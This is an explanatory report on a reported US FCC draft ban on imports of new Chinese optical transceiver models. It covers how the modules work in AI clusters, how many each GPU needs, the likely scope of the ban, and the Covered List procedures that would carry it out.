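# The US draft ban on Chinese optical transceivers in data centers: equipment, suppliers and replacement costs

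## What does an optical transceiver do in an AI data center?

An optical transceiver, also called an optical module, turns electrical signals into light for a fiber link and turns light back into electrical signals at the other end. One end of the transceiver plugs into a socket on a server or network switch, and the other takes a fiber cable. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes in *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) that almost every switch port in a modern data center runs through a transceiver, and that every high-speed network card plugs into one.

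AI data centers need unusually many optical transceivers because operators spread one large AI model over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) discusses press reports that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. The ban's effect would depend partly on how many transceivers each cluster of chips needs and how soon each transceiver model is replaced by the next.

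### From one AI chip to another

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack now common in large clusters, holds 72 of them, four to a tray. Copper cables inside the rack join the GPUs into a scale-up network, which *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) defines as one tightly coupled system with high bandwidth and low, predictable delay. A separate scale-out network joins the racks to one another and contains most of the optical modules in such clusters.

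When a GPU in one rack sends partial results to a GPU in another, it first passes the data to a network card on its own tray. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has its own card, which can send 800 gigabits per second. The card sends the data as an electrical signal to its transceiver, which converts the signal to light. The light travels through a fiber to a switch at the end of the row, where a second transceiver in the switch's front panel converts it back to an electrical signal. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) estimates that this signal crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of copper to reach the switch chip. The chip then reads the data's destination and picks an outgoing port.

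If both GPUs connect to the same switch, the message travels over one fiber to the switch and another to the receiving card. Each fiber needs a transceiver at both ends, so the message goes through four transceivers. In a large cluster, most pairs of GPUs do not share a switch. For those pairs, the first switch (a "leaf") passes the message up to a second layer (the "spine"), which passes it down to another leaf. That route uses four fibers and eight transceivers. A third layer of switches raises the number of transceivers to twelve.

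Ordinary corporate data centers needed much less optical equipment. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that the first switch in those data centers sat in the same rack as the servers, close enough for copper cables. Designers of AI clusters moved that switch to the end of the row, so now even the first link, from network card to switch, has to be optical.

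### Inside the module

The signal loses strength and sharpness on its way from the network card or switch chip to the module. In most fast modules, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal, re-times it and prepares it for the fiber. Fast modules use four levels of brightness rather than just switching the light on and off, so each pulse carries two bits instead of one.

A laser supplies a steady beam. A driver circuit amplifies the DSP's output and feeds it to a modulator, which varies the beam's brightness to match the signal. Some modules combine the laser and modulator in one component, an electro-absorption modulated laser, while others pair a continuous laser with a separate modulator. At the receiving end, a photodetector turns the incoming light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the DSP determines which of the four brightness levels each pulse had.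 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, also lists clock recovery (extracting the timing from the signal) and error correction among the techniques that 800G modules use. Every module has a transmitter and a receiver because traffic runs in both directions at once.

Nearly all modern transceivers also contain a microcontroller, a small computer that runs embedded firmware, according to the vendor guide *What is optical module function?*. The microcontroller monitors the module's temperature, laser power and other readings, and reports to the switch or server.

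The DSP attracts the most complaints of all these parts. Patel and colleagues say it draws nearly half the power of one type of 800G module and makes up 20 to 30% of the cost of a typical module's parts. Juniper puts its share of the cost at more than a quarter. Some manufacturers therefore offer linear pluggable optics, which are modules without a DSP that leave the signal clean-up to the chip in the switch or network card. According to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), they should be 25 to 50% more power-efficient than conventional modules. But Patel and colleagues judged that, as of January 2026, these modules had not been widely adopted.

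### Speeds, sockets and the limits of copper

Modules labeled 400G, 800G and 1.6T carry 400 gigabits, 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. An 800G module moves 100 gigabytes per second each way, split across several parallel channels, or lanes. Microsoft Research's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* describes an 800G link as eight lanes of 100 gigabits. The IEEE P802.3dj Task Force's *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives* (2024), which sets the goals for the next Ethernet standard, calls for lanes of 200 gigabits, with four for 800G and eight for 1.6T. At least two designs can therefore deliver 800G, and a switch built around one lane speed does not automatically accept a module built around the other.

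Modules come in standard shapes, called form factors, with standard electrical contacts. The most important here are OSFP and QSFP-DD. Cisco, for instance, sells one switch with 64 OSFP sockets for 800G modules and another with 32 QSFP-DD sockets for 400G modules. Because the sockets follow published standards, a buyer can generally choose its transceiver supplier separately from its switch supplier, and a technician can replace a failed module by hand. Easy replacement matters because optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper ones, according to Microsoft Research.

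Given that failure rate and the extra power that optics consume, operators would use copper everywhere if it could carry signals far enough. Copper loses more of a signal the faster the signal changes and the further it travels. At 200 gigabits per lane, NVIDIA estimates a loss of up to 22 decibels between the switch chip and a module in the front panel of the same box. A 22-decibel loss leaves about 0.6% of the signal's power. The IEEE task force asked for a reach of at least one meter from copper cables at this lane speed and at least 500 meters from fiber. Patel and colleagues put copper's maximum reach at two meters.

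Chips in the ends of a copper cable can restore the signal and extend the cable's reach somewhat. The baseline network in *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), a simulation study, uses plain copper for links up to 2 meters, copper with these chips for links of 2 to 5 meters, and fiber for longer links. A 5-meter cable reaches a few neighboring racks but not across a hall.

### How many modules each GPU needs

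Cisco's (2026) reference design for GB300 clusters lists the number of modules in the scale-out network between GPUs. The largest version with two layers of switches has 4,608 GPUs and uses 18,432 modules, or four per GPU: 4,608 in the network cards, 4,608 at the leaf switches facing those cards, and 9,216 for the links between leaf and spine. A cluster of 9,216 GPUs in the same family has three layers and uses 9,216 + 9,216 + 36,864 = 55,296 modules, or six per GPU.

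Other published designs use fewer modules per GPU. For a two-layer cluster of about 18,000 GB300 GPUs, Patel and colleagues count 18,432 modules of 800G and 27,648 of 1.6T, or 2.5 per GPU. *Major Components*, NVIDIA's parts list for its DGX SuperPOD, covers 576 computers. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists eight GPUs in each, for a total of 4,608. *Major Components* lists 4,608 modules on the computers, 4,608 between leaf and spine switches, and 2,034 on the leaf switches facing the computers. The 2,034 looks like a misprint for 2,304, the number needed for 4,608 links at two links per module. With that correction, the ratio is also 2.5.

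| Design | GPUs | Switch layers | Modules | Modules per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 800G modules throughout | 4,608 | 2 | 18,432 | 4 |
| Cisco, 800G modules throughout | 9,216 | 3 | 55,296 | 6 |
| Patel and colleagues, 1.6T modules in switches | 18,432 | 2 | 46,080 | 2.5 |
| NVIDIA, twin-port modules in switches | 4,608 | 2 | 11,520 (corrected) | 2.5 |

The gap comes from the speed of the modules in the switches. Each GPU's 800 gigabits per second of traffic crosses one link per layer of switches, and each link has a module at both ends, so a layer adds two modules per GPU if every module runs at 800G. A 1.6T module in a switch carries the traffic of two GPUs, so it counts as half a module per GPU. A two-layer network then needs 2.5 modules per GPU, with one in the network card, half at the leaf switch, and half at each end of the link between leaf and spine. A third layer would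 raise the total to 3.5.

Operators can also use fewer modules by accepting less bandwidth. In a Cisco (2026) design for smaller clusters, 1,152 GPUs need four modules each if both halves of every network card are in use, but 2.5 each if only one half is.

These counts exclude the storage and management networks. Cisco's full parts list comes to about 5.2 optical modules per GPU for the 4,608-GPU cluster and about 7.3 for the 9,216-GPU cluster, although many of the extra modules are slower, at 100G to 400G.

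NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a figure of six transceivers per GPU in a March 2025 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He was describing a cluster of 250,000 GPUs with an extra layer of switches, and put each transceiver at 30 watts, or 180 watts per GPU. Cisco's three-layer design supports the figure of six, but it is at the high end of the range, and Huang was introducing a product meant to eliminate the transceivers.

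The Foundation for American Innovation writes that a typical AI data center contains millions of transceivers. One million transceivers would serve about 167,000 GPUs at six per GPU, or 400,000 at 2.5 per GPU, so the description fits the largest sites better than typical ones. The Foundation also gives a figure of nearly 18,500 transceivers for a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, but this is hard to use because it does not give the cluster's size.

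### Moving the optics next to the chip

Huang was introducing a switch with co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip instead of in pluggable modules. This shortens the electrical path from tens of centimeters to tens of millimeters, so the signal degrades too little to need repair by a DSP. By NVIDIA's figures, the loss drops from 22 decibels to about 4, which leaves about 40% of the signal's power. NVIDIA says the fiber then plugs directly into the switch. Because the lasers are the parts most likely to fail, NVIDIA keeps them outside the package, in replaceable modules on the front panel.

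Near-packaged optics place the optical parts close to the chip but on a separate base, in a socket, so a technician can still detach them. Patel and colleagues caution that the industry uses the term in more than one sense.

Pluggable modules have lasted because they offered a convenient balance between performance, flexibility and serviceability, according to *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026). NVIDIA planned to sell its first co-packaged switches in early 2026, for InfiniBand (a rival to Ethernet in AI clusters), and Ethernet versions in the second half of the year. Patel and colleagues did not expect hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centers) to adopt them quickly for links between racks. They estimated that the switches would save at most 7% of a cluster's total cost and 4% of its power. But a fault in the optics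 could disable a whole switch, and buyers who can now make many module suppliers compete would have to bargain with a few switch vendors.

### Brands, makers and new models

Optical modules often carry the name of the company that sells them, which may not be the company that built them. Cisco's designs list every module under a Cisco part number, which does not identify the factory. NVIDIA sells modules under the name LinkX at higher prices than those Patel and colleagues call generic. Counterpoint Research compares Zhongji Innolight, a leading Chinese manufacturer, to Foxconn, which assembles electronics that other companies sell under their own brands.

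Counterpoint Research reports that Chinese module makers buy DSPs from the US companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. In Southeast Asia, the Chinese companies also do much of the final assembly for US customers. A module with an American label could therefore have been assembled in Thailand by a Chinese manufacturer, using an American DSP and a Japanese laser, so an operator cannot tell from the labels how many Chinese modules it owns.

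Transceiver models also go out of date quickly. Huang described a yearly release cycle for NVIDIA products, and when network cards and switches double in speed, the modules must too. Faster lanes require a new DSP and lasers, modulators and photodetectors that can handle the higher speed, which in practice means a new model. If an old module works in a new switch at all, it limits the port to the old speed.

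Manufacturers do not wait for standards to be finished. D'Ambrosia (2026) reported on an IEEE mailing list that the Ethernet standard covering 1.6T was still in its final rounds of voting in August 2026, but 1.6T modules were already part of cluster designs by then. Standards bodies have also begun work on lanes of 400 gigabits per second and links faster than 1.6T, according to *Performance Optimization of Short Reach Optical Interconnects based on Direct Detection* (2026). An operator that could buy only today's models would be unable to run ports built for those faster links at full speed.

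## Which equipment does the draft cover, and which does it leave out?

New models of Chinese optical transceivers are the only equipment that Reuters has named as a target of the draft. The FCC has not published the text, so outsiders know its scope only from reporters' unnamed sources. Lawyers infer the rest by analogy with the FCC's recent bans on other products.

### What reporters learned

The FCC was drafting a rule to bar imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters report that broke the story on August 4, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*, citing the same report, adds that the FCC wanted the rule to take effect before the end of the year. It also says the administration feared that someone could use Chinese modules to steal data,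 install malware or disrupt a data center. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on Chinese-made transceivers without limiting it to new models. This appears to be a mistake, since Reuters still described the ban as limited to new models in November.

POLITICO reported the same day that the administration was weighing whether to bar imports of Chinese transceivers, citing its own sources, three industry officials familiar with the deliberations (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). The officials said the administration could do so by adding the equipment to a list of gear and companies that it considers a national security risk. That description matches the Covered List, the FCC's list of communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable risk. POLITICO's account supports Reuters on the product and adds a likely method. It does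 not distinguish new models from old ones, and "weighing" suggests a less settled plan than "drafting".

The November article, AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), repeats the August scope without adding to it. Three people told Reuters that the measure was moving forward but that the administration could still shelve it.

The FCC had announced no transceiver entry by September 2, according to *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Some headlines suggest the FCC has gone further. Martindale's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) uses the word "proposes", which normally refers to a published document open to public comment.

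*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and a South Korean article, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026), appeared two weeks later. Both concern a separate FCC rule on components, though their headlines seem to contradict the draft ban. Under that rule, the FCC (2026) refuses to clear certain devices if they contain a "logic-bearing" part, such as a semiconductor, from a company named on the Covered List. Several commenters, including two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, had cited optical transceivers as an example of such parts. 권 reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that the final rule left them out.

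Including them would have changed little for the largest Chinese suppliers, because the Covered List did not name Zhongji Innolight or its main Chinese rival, Eoptolink. The FCC had also asked whether to ban parts from any company under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have affected both, but it found too little support for the idea and put it off. These decisions did not determine whether the draft import ban would go ahead, and Reuters found that it was still advancing in November.

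### New, authorized and installed modules

Most electronic devices need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC gives no new authorizations to equipment on its Covered List. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), companies can keep importing and selling a device that the FCC authorized before the listing, but any new model or variant needs a new authorization.

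Reuters's sources did not define "new". If the transceiver ban works like the FCC's earlier bans, the word will mean "not yet authorized on the day of the listing". An operator could keep buying an 800G module that the FCC had already cleared, including to replace one that failed. It could not import a faster Chinese module released later, or one already developed but not yet cleared.

Even authorized models might be hard to keep up to date. FCC rules bar manufacturers from modifying covered equipment, and the FCC (2026) has had to issue waivers so that owners of older robots and inverters can still get security updates. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* describes a waiver for router software and firmware updates that runs until March 1, 2027. The FCC has also let some router makers change hardware. Transceivers run firmware too, and a manufacturer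 that switched laser suppliers might need similar permission.

No press account suggests that operators would have to remove modules they have already installed. The FCC has not required removal in comparable cases. When it ended imports of older Huawei and ZTE models in June 2026, it let owners keep using the ones they had.

That June order, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), also shows that the protection for authorized models can end. In October 2025, the FCC created a procedure for stopping imports of equipment it had already authorized. It has so far completed the procedure only for equipment listed in 2024 or before, so the recent bans on drones, routers, inverters and robots are not included. But the law firm Pillsbury reports that the FCC has since proposed to stop imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones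 that it had already authorized.

In the short run, a second step like this would matter more for transceivers than the first, because it would cut off spares. In the June proceeding, Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, asked the FCC to exempt spare parts and replacements. The FCC refused, saying an exemption would defeat the purpose of the prohibition. Optical links fail often enough that an operator with many transceivers of one Chinese model would soon have to find a compatible substitute.

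### Did anyone report a wider ban?

Two outlets described a much broader measure. Leong's HotHardware article, *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (2026), lists networking equipment, servers and storage arrays alongside transceivers. Leong expected either the FCC or the Commerce Department to issue the measure, citing "sources familiar with the draft policy".

It is unclear whether Leong spoke to those sources. Leong does not say how many there were or what positions they held, and credits no other outlet. The article appeared on the same day as the Reuters report and puts Innolight's share of the global market at 27%, the figure that Tom's Hardware takes from Reuters. This overlap suggests, but does not prove, that Leong worked at least partly from Reuters. The three officials who spoke to POLITICO were worried about the scope of the ban and had good reason to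 mention servers, but they spoke only of transceivers in the part of their account that Hendel and Desrochers reported.

The other article, The Next Web's *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*, names Reuters as its source and does not mention transceivers. It describes switches, servers, storage and management chips as "most likely in the frame", but this is the outlet's guess, and it reports that officials were still writing the list.

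A day later, The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* described the transceiver plan and said that it "narrows" a broader draft. The outlet's understanding of the plan had probably changed, rather than the plan itself. The Next Web gives no evidence that officials had dropped servers and switches overnight, and the second article also relies on Reuters. Reuters may have caused the confusion, because its November article opens with a plan to block "Chinese data centre equipment" and then names only transceivers.

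No confirmed second source reports a ban on Chinese servers or storage. Leong's article is weak evidence of such a ban, and The Next Web's articles add no further evidence. Officials could still be considering one without reporters knowing.

### What remains unknown

The largest gap is the meaning of "Chinese". The FCC could go by the country where a factory stands or by the company that runs it. It could also follow its recent Covered List entries for drones, routers, inverters and robots, which cover products made in any foreign country, not just China. Arnold & Porter expects this last approach if the pattern holds, and warns that it would cover transceivers that US companies design at home and assemble abroad. A Chinese commentary on the Reuters report, 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), also notes that these entries in principle cover anything produced outside the United States.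 It criticizes many analysts for confusing the Covered List with rules on government purchasing and product origin.

The choice of definition matters most for modules that Chinese companies assemble in Southeast Asia. The table applies each possible definition to five kinds of module.

| Module | Barred if "Chinese" means made in China? | Barred if it means made by a Chinese company? | Barred if the rule covers all foreign-produced modules? |
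|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, factory in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company, factory in Thailand | No | Yes | Yes |
| US company, factory in China | Yes | No | Yes |
| US company, factory in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| US company, factory in the US, mostly foreign parts | No | No | Probably |

The last row depends on a test that the FCC took from federal purchasing rules. In its revised entry for inverters, the FCC (2026) counts a product as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of its total component costs. The threshold rises to 75% for deliveries from 2029. A module assembled in Texas would not count as domestic if its laser, chips and circuit board mostly came from abroad.

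If the draft defined covered equipment by company, a module's label would not be a reliable guide, because the brand on it may not be the maker's. The FCC considers all the circumstances when it decides who "produced" a device. Its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) says the agency clarified the term in 2025 so that companies could not escape a listing by rebranding a product or making only part of it. A module produced by a listed company would therefore still be covered if it carried a Cisco or NVIDIA part number.

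It is also unclear whether the ban would cover optics that aren't pluggable modules. The research firm TrendForce thinks it could include co-packaged and near-packaged optics, but Reuters's sources mentioned only transceivers. Earlier entries on the Covered List differ on whether they include components. The drone entry also covers "critical components", while those for routers, inverters and robots name only the finished product. Officials could follow the drone entry and add the optical parts inside a switch. If they followed the router entry instead, a foreign switch with built-in Chinese optics might still get its authorization, because the FCC would be assessing a switch rather than a transceiver.

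The new rule on components would probably not close that gap. The FCC limited it to Covered List entries that name a company, so an entry based on the place of production would not trigger it. No one has reported how customs officers would treat a switch that arrives with Chinese pluggable modules already installed.

The draft might also have limits that no reporter has described. Electronics360 points out that telecom and corporate networks also use optical transceivers, many of which are much slower than the 800G and 1.6T modules in AI clusters. A rule could apply to all of them, or only to modules above a certain speed or for use in data centers. In Arnold & Porter's view, the definitions in the underlying security findings largely determine what these bans cover.

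Those definitions can change soon after publication. The FCC exempted some foreign drones about two weeks after it listed them in December 2025, and later removed toy drones. It rewrote the inverter entry after 23 days. Officials can also exempt individual products through a Conditional Approval, and Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver ban to allow this too.

No outlet has reported a transition period, and precedent gives buyers little reason to expect one. The inverter entry took effect immediately, according to Pillsbury. In the June proceeding on older Huawei and ZTE equipment, two industry groups, NCTA and USTelecom, asked for a longer and more flexible transition. The FCC gave importers ten days from publication in the *Federal Register*, arguing that a longer wait would encourage them to flood the market before the deadline. A ban on new models alone would disrupt buyers less, since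 they could still buy authorized ones.

### Rules on other Chinese equipment in a data center

The FCC already restricts some other Chinese equipment that a data center might contain. The table shows Covered List status as of August 20, 2026, the date of the inverter revision.

| Equipment | Entry on the Covered List |
|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE switches and routers | Yes, since March 2021 |
| Data-center switches and routers from other Chinese companies | No general entry |
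| Home routers | Yes, if foreign-produced, since March 2026 |
| Servers and storage | No separate entry |
| Power inverters | Yes, if foreign-produced, grid-interactive and able to communicate, since July 2026 |
| Batteries | No |
| Optical transceivers | No separate entry |

**Switches and routers.** The entries for Huawei and ZTE cover their "telecommunications equipment", which on a plain reading includes network switches and probably the two companies' own optical modules. The FCC stopped authorizing new models in November 2022 but let companies keep importing those it had already authorized. The June 2026 order banned those imports too, starting July 16, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The FCC judged that the older models posed as great a risk as the newer ones and that US buyers had had years to find alternatives.

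The FCC's order banned the import and marketing of the companies' equipment but left its authorizations in place. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the order as revoking those authorizations. The difference matters to anyone who still runs a Huawei switch, because the FCC allows continued use only if the device was bought legally and still has its authorization.

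Switches from other companies can now fail to get FCC authorization if they contain Huawei or ZTE parts. The component rule took effect on September 8, 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. For example, the FCC will no longer authorize a new switch with a Huawei semiconductor. The rule does not affect a switch whose only Chinese parts come from companies that are not on the list.

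The ban on foreign routers does not affect data centers because it covers only consumer-grade devices that are "primarily intended for residential use" and that customers can install themselves, as Morrison Foerster notes. The FCC therefore has no general ban on Chinese switches or routers built for data centers, apart from those made by Huawei and ZTE.

**Servers and storage** have no category of their own on the Covered List, though a Huawei or ZTE server might fall under those companies' existing entries if the FCC treats it as telecommunications equipment. According to 观察者网, Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and restricts the agencies' dealings with some contractors that use it. Cloud companies that sell to the government have to take that law into account, but it does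 not stop a private operator from buying a Chinese server.

**Power inverters.** An inverter turns direct current, such as that from a battery or solar panel, into the alternating current that most equipment uses. The FCC (2026) added foreign-produced inverters to the Covered List on July 28, regardless of the maker's nationality. Officials feared that a foreign company could switch the devices off remotely or use them to collect data. In *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Wiley expected the ban to affect many industries, including data centers, whose battery backup systems contain inverters.

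The August 20 revision probably removed much of that backup equipment, because the entry now covers only inverters meant to run in parallel with the electric utility and sometimes deliver power to it. This seems to exclude backup systems that supply the building only when the grid fails. The entry would still cover systems that also sell stored power back to the grid, as well as the inverters of an on-site solar plant connected to the grid. The FCC also exempted inverters that qualify for a US tax credit for domestic manufacturing.

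The revision made the entry stricter, or at least clearer, in one respect. The July definition referred to components that communicate by Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a "similar connection", so a manufacturer could have argued that a wired inverter was exempt. The August text adds Ethernet and other wired links, and includes inverters merely designed to accept a communications component. As with other recent entries, companies may continue to import models that the FCC authorized before the listing.

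The Covered List has no entry for batteries, so a Chinese battery bank could enter the country even if the FCC barred the inverter sold with it. The buyer would then have to pair the batteries with an inverter that was domestic, exempt or already authorized.

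## How would the FCC carry out the ban?

The FCC would probably add optical transceivers to the Covered List, the method that POLITICO's sources described in August. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says Reuters has also reported that such a listing is under consideration. The steps below are inferred from how the FCC handled drones, routers, inverters and robots.

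### From a security finding to an import ban

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act (Secure Networks Act) has required the FCC to keep the Covered List since 2020, but the FCC can add equipment only after another body determines that the equipment poses a national security risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), that determination can come from a national security agency, an interagency body with security expertise, the Commerce Department, or Congress. Once one of them makes a determination, the FCC must list the equipment. Chris McGuire, who filed comments with the agency, asked it to list every chipmaker that Congress had restricted from government procurement in a 2023 defense act. The FCC replied that it could not add to the list on its own initiative.

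To be listed under the act, equipment must also be able to route or reveal user data, allow someone to disrupt a network remotely, or "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The last criterion is very broad. The FCC notes that recent determinations have included concerns about dependence on foreign supply chains as well as compromised communications. Officials might therefore be able to list transceivers without showing that anyone had tampered with one.

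For the recent entries, agencies convened by the White House made the determination, and the FCC acted on it almost at once. The finding on routers is dated Friday, March 20, 2026, and the FCC listed them the following Monday. It listed inverters and robots one day after the findings on them. Goel and colleagues explain that the FCC does not reassess how serious the threat is. Suppliers of transceivers might therefore not see the definition of the banned equipment until the day it takes effect.

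The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 directed the FCC to stop authorizing equipment on its Covered List, and the agency adopted rules to do so in 2022. Companies may not import or market equipment that lacks authorization because it is on the list. The FCC is concerned that its import rules leave a gap, since they let companies bring in up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and product development. At four modules per GPU, that would be enough for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. The FCC has proposed a limit of 40 units for covered equipment.

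In principle, the FCC could also write a transceiver rule under the Communications Act, the older law that gives it authority over devices that emit radio energy. It relied partly on that law in July 2026, when it restricted components from companies on the Covered List. But that rule built on existing security determinations, and adding transceivers to the Covered List would be much faster than writing a new rule.

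The Commerce Department can also restrict technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries, and it has used this power on connected vehicles. In *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), Morgan Lewis describes the administration as starting to use the Covered List instead. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the shift raises serious questions about the future of the Commerce office responsible for these restrictions. Goel and colleagues say the FCC is an attractive choice partly because nearly everything with digital circuitry needs its authorization.

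They also point out that the FCC's listings are hard to challenge in court. An FCC bureau announces them, and the agency has argued that companies must appeal to the full Commission before they can sue. Challengers can still win on definitions. Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese surveillance camera makers, sued over the 2022 rules, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" unjustifiably broad. The FCC did not adopt a new definition until July 2026. A transceiver maker with a good legal argument could miss out on selling several generations of products while it waited.

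### How transceivers get authorized today

A transceiver needs FCC authorization because its electronics give off radio energy as a by-product. The FCC calls such a device an unintentional radiator. Equipment meant for businesses rather than homes is Class A, and eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* lets suppliers of Class A digital devices choose between two procedures.

FCC rules provide two ways to authorize equipment. For certification, the supplier submits test results and a signed application to a private certification body that acts for the FCC, and the product receives an FCC ID in a public database. Under a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the supplier has the product tested, declares that it meets the rules and includes a compliance statement with it, but does not file anything with the FCC.

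NVIDIA's *Absolute Maximum Specifications* for one of its transceivers states that the device complies with the Class A rules, and Cisco lists compliance with the same part of the FCC's rules for its 800G modules. Neither document names the procedure used. Most suppliers presumably use the declaration, since the rules allow it and it is cheaper and quicker.

Some modules may need no authorization of their own. The rules exempt a peripheral or subassembly that its maker sells to an equipment manufacturer "for further fabrication". The manufacturer must then get the finished product authorized. A module that Innolight sold to a switch maker for factory installation might qualify, but one sold directly to a data center operator would not, unless the operator was building its own equipment.

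A listing would close all three routes to the US market for covered transceivers. Under the FCC's 2022 rules, covered equipment cannot get certification, use a supplier's declaration of conformity or rely on an exemption.

However, the current system would make it hard to tell new models from old ones, because the FCC keeps no database of products authorized by declaration. If a shipment of 1.6T modules arrived a month after the listing, customs officers would have to rely on the supplier's own records to check whether it had declared that model in time. A supplier that does not need the FCC's approval can also prepare for a ban by testing and declaring its next models early, and the whole industry has known a ban was possible since Reuters reported on it in August.

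The FCC has proposed two changes that would limit this freedom. The first would require suppliers to register every product authorized by declaration, under a public identification number. The second would require certification for every device in a "Covered List sector", meaning a type of product that has a Covered List entry based on where it is made. A US company that built its transceivers entirely in the United States would then have to certify them too, even though the ban would not apply to it.

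### Who made it, or where?

Until December 2025, every entry on the Covered List depended on who produced the equipment or provided the service. The entries for Huawei and ZTE cover the two companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates, wherever their factories are. The drone entry added that month was the first to cover a type of product according to where it is made. The later entries for routers, inverters and robots do the same.

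The drone listing used both approaches. It covers all foreign-produced drones and, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action*, goes further for the Chinese companies DJI and Autel through a defense act that names them. That part of the listing also covers their communications and video equipment and some joint ventures and licensing partners. Officials could similarly list all foreign-produced transceivers and also name Innolight.

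**Producer-based entries** depend on the phrase "produced by", which the FCC reads broadly. A company probably counts as a producer if it has substantial responsibility for any major stage of making a device, including design, manufacturing, assembly and development. One device can have several producers. The FCC has proposed to write this definition into its rules, but one maker of communications modules wants to narrow it and another wants to broaden it. Eagle Electronics, a US company, fears that the definition would stop Americans from taking over a foreign design and improving it in the US, so it asks for an exception where a US company has sole control of the design and firmware and has paid for an independent security review. Telit Cinterion wants to count anyone who signs a device's firmware or controls its updates. The dispute would affect a US company that made transceivers under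 license from Innolight.

**Production-location entries** depend on the "domestic end product" test, which the FCC took from federal purchasing rules and applied to inverters. Its 65% threshold for domestic parts would be hard for transceivers to meet. A DSP accounts for 20 to 30% of the cost of a typical module's parts, so one fabricated abroad would use up most of the 35% left for foreign parts. Once the threshold rises in 2029, the DSP alone might exceed the limit on foreign parts.

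Morrison Foerster's description of the FCC's test includes an exception for certain commercial off-the-shelf products, but the FCC mentions the exception only in passing and does not explain how it would apply. Transceivers are standard commercial products. If the exception applied to them, a transceiver assembled in the United States could qualify as domestic even if most of its parts were foreign.

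The FCC is also considering stricter tests. It has asked whether a product should count as foreign if engineers abroad designed or developed it, and whether to require that "all or virtually all" of its parts be American. Under the first test, a module that Innolight designed in China would count as foreign even if it were made in a US factory. The FCC has also asked about a looser test based on the rules of origin in trade law.

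### Exemptions and updates

A company whose product is covered by an entry based on where products are made can apply for a Conditional Approval from the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security, depending on the product. According to Morrison Foerster, applicants must disclose every owner with a stake of 5% or more, the country of origin of every component, and who controls the software updates. They must also submit a plan for making the product in the United States, with dates and committed spending, and report on the plan every quarter. An applicant that knowingly misleads the government may never apply again.

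The approvals can come quickly. The FCC announced the first router approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, 22 days after the listing, and Amazon got one for its own routers a week later. Drone makers waited almost three months. All of these approvals expire, so a supplier would have to plan its factories without knowing whether it could still sell the product in a few years.

Conditional Approvals may be central to the transceiver plan. The Chinese commentary republished by 观察者网 cites Reuters as saying that officials might restrict new models of all foreign transceivers and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. This account is secondhand, and the Reuters report itself relied on unnamed sources, but the approach would fit the FCC's actions since December. The ban could formally cover all foreign modules but in practice block mainly Chinese ones, with security officials deciding company by company.

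Models authorized before the listing would instead need a waiver for software and firmware updates. Arnold & Porter notes that the FCC has issued one for each category of equipment listed by production location. The FCC has extended the router waiver from March 2027 to January 2029 and has proposed to permanently allow such updates.

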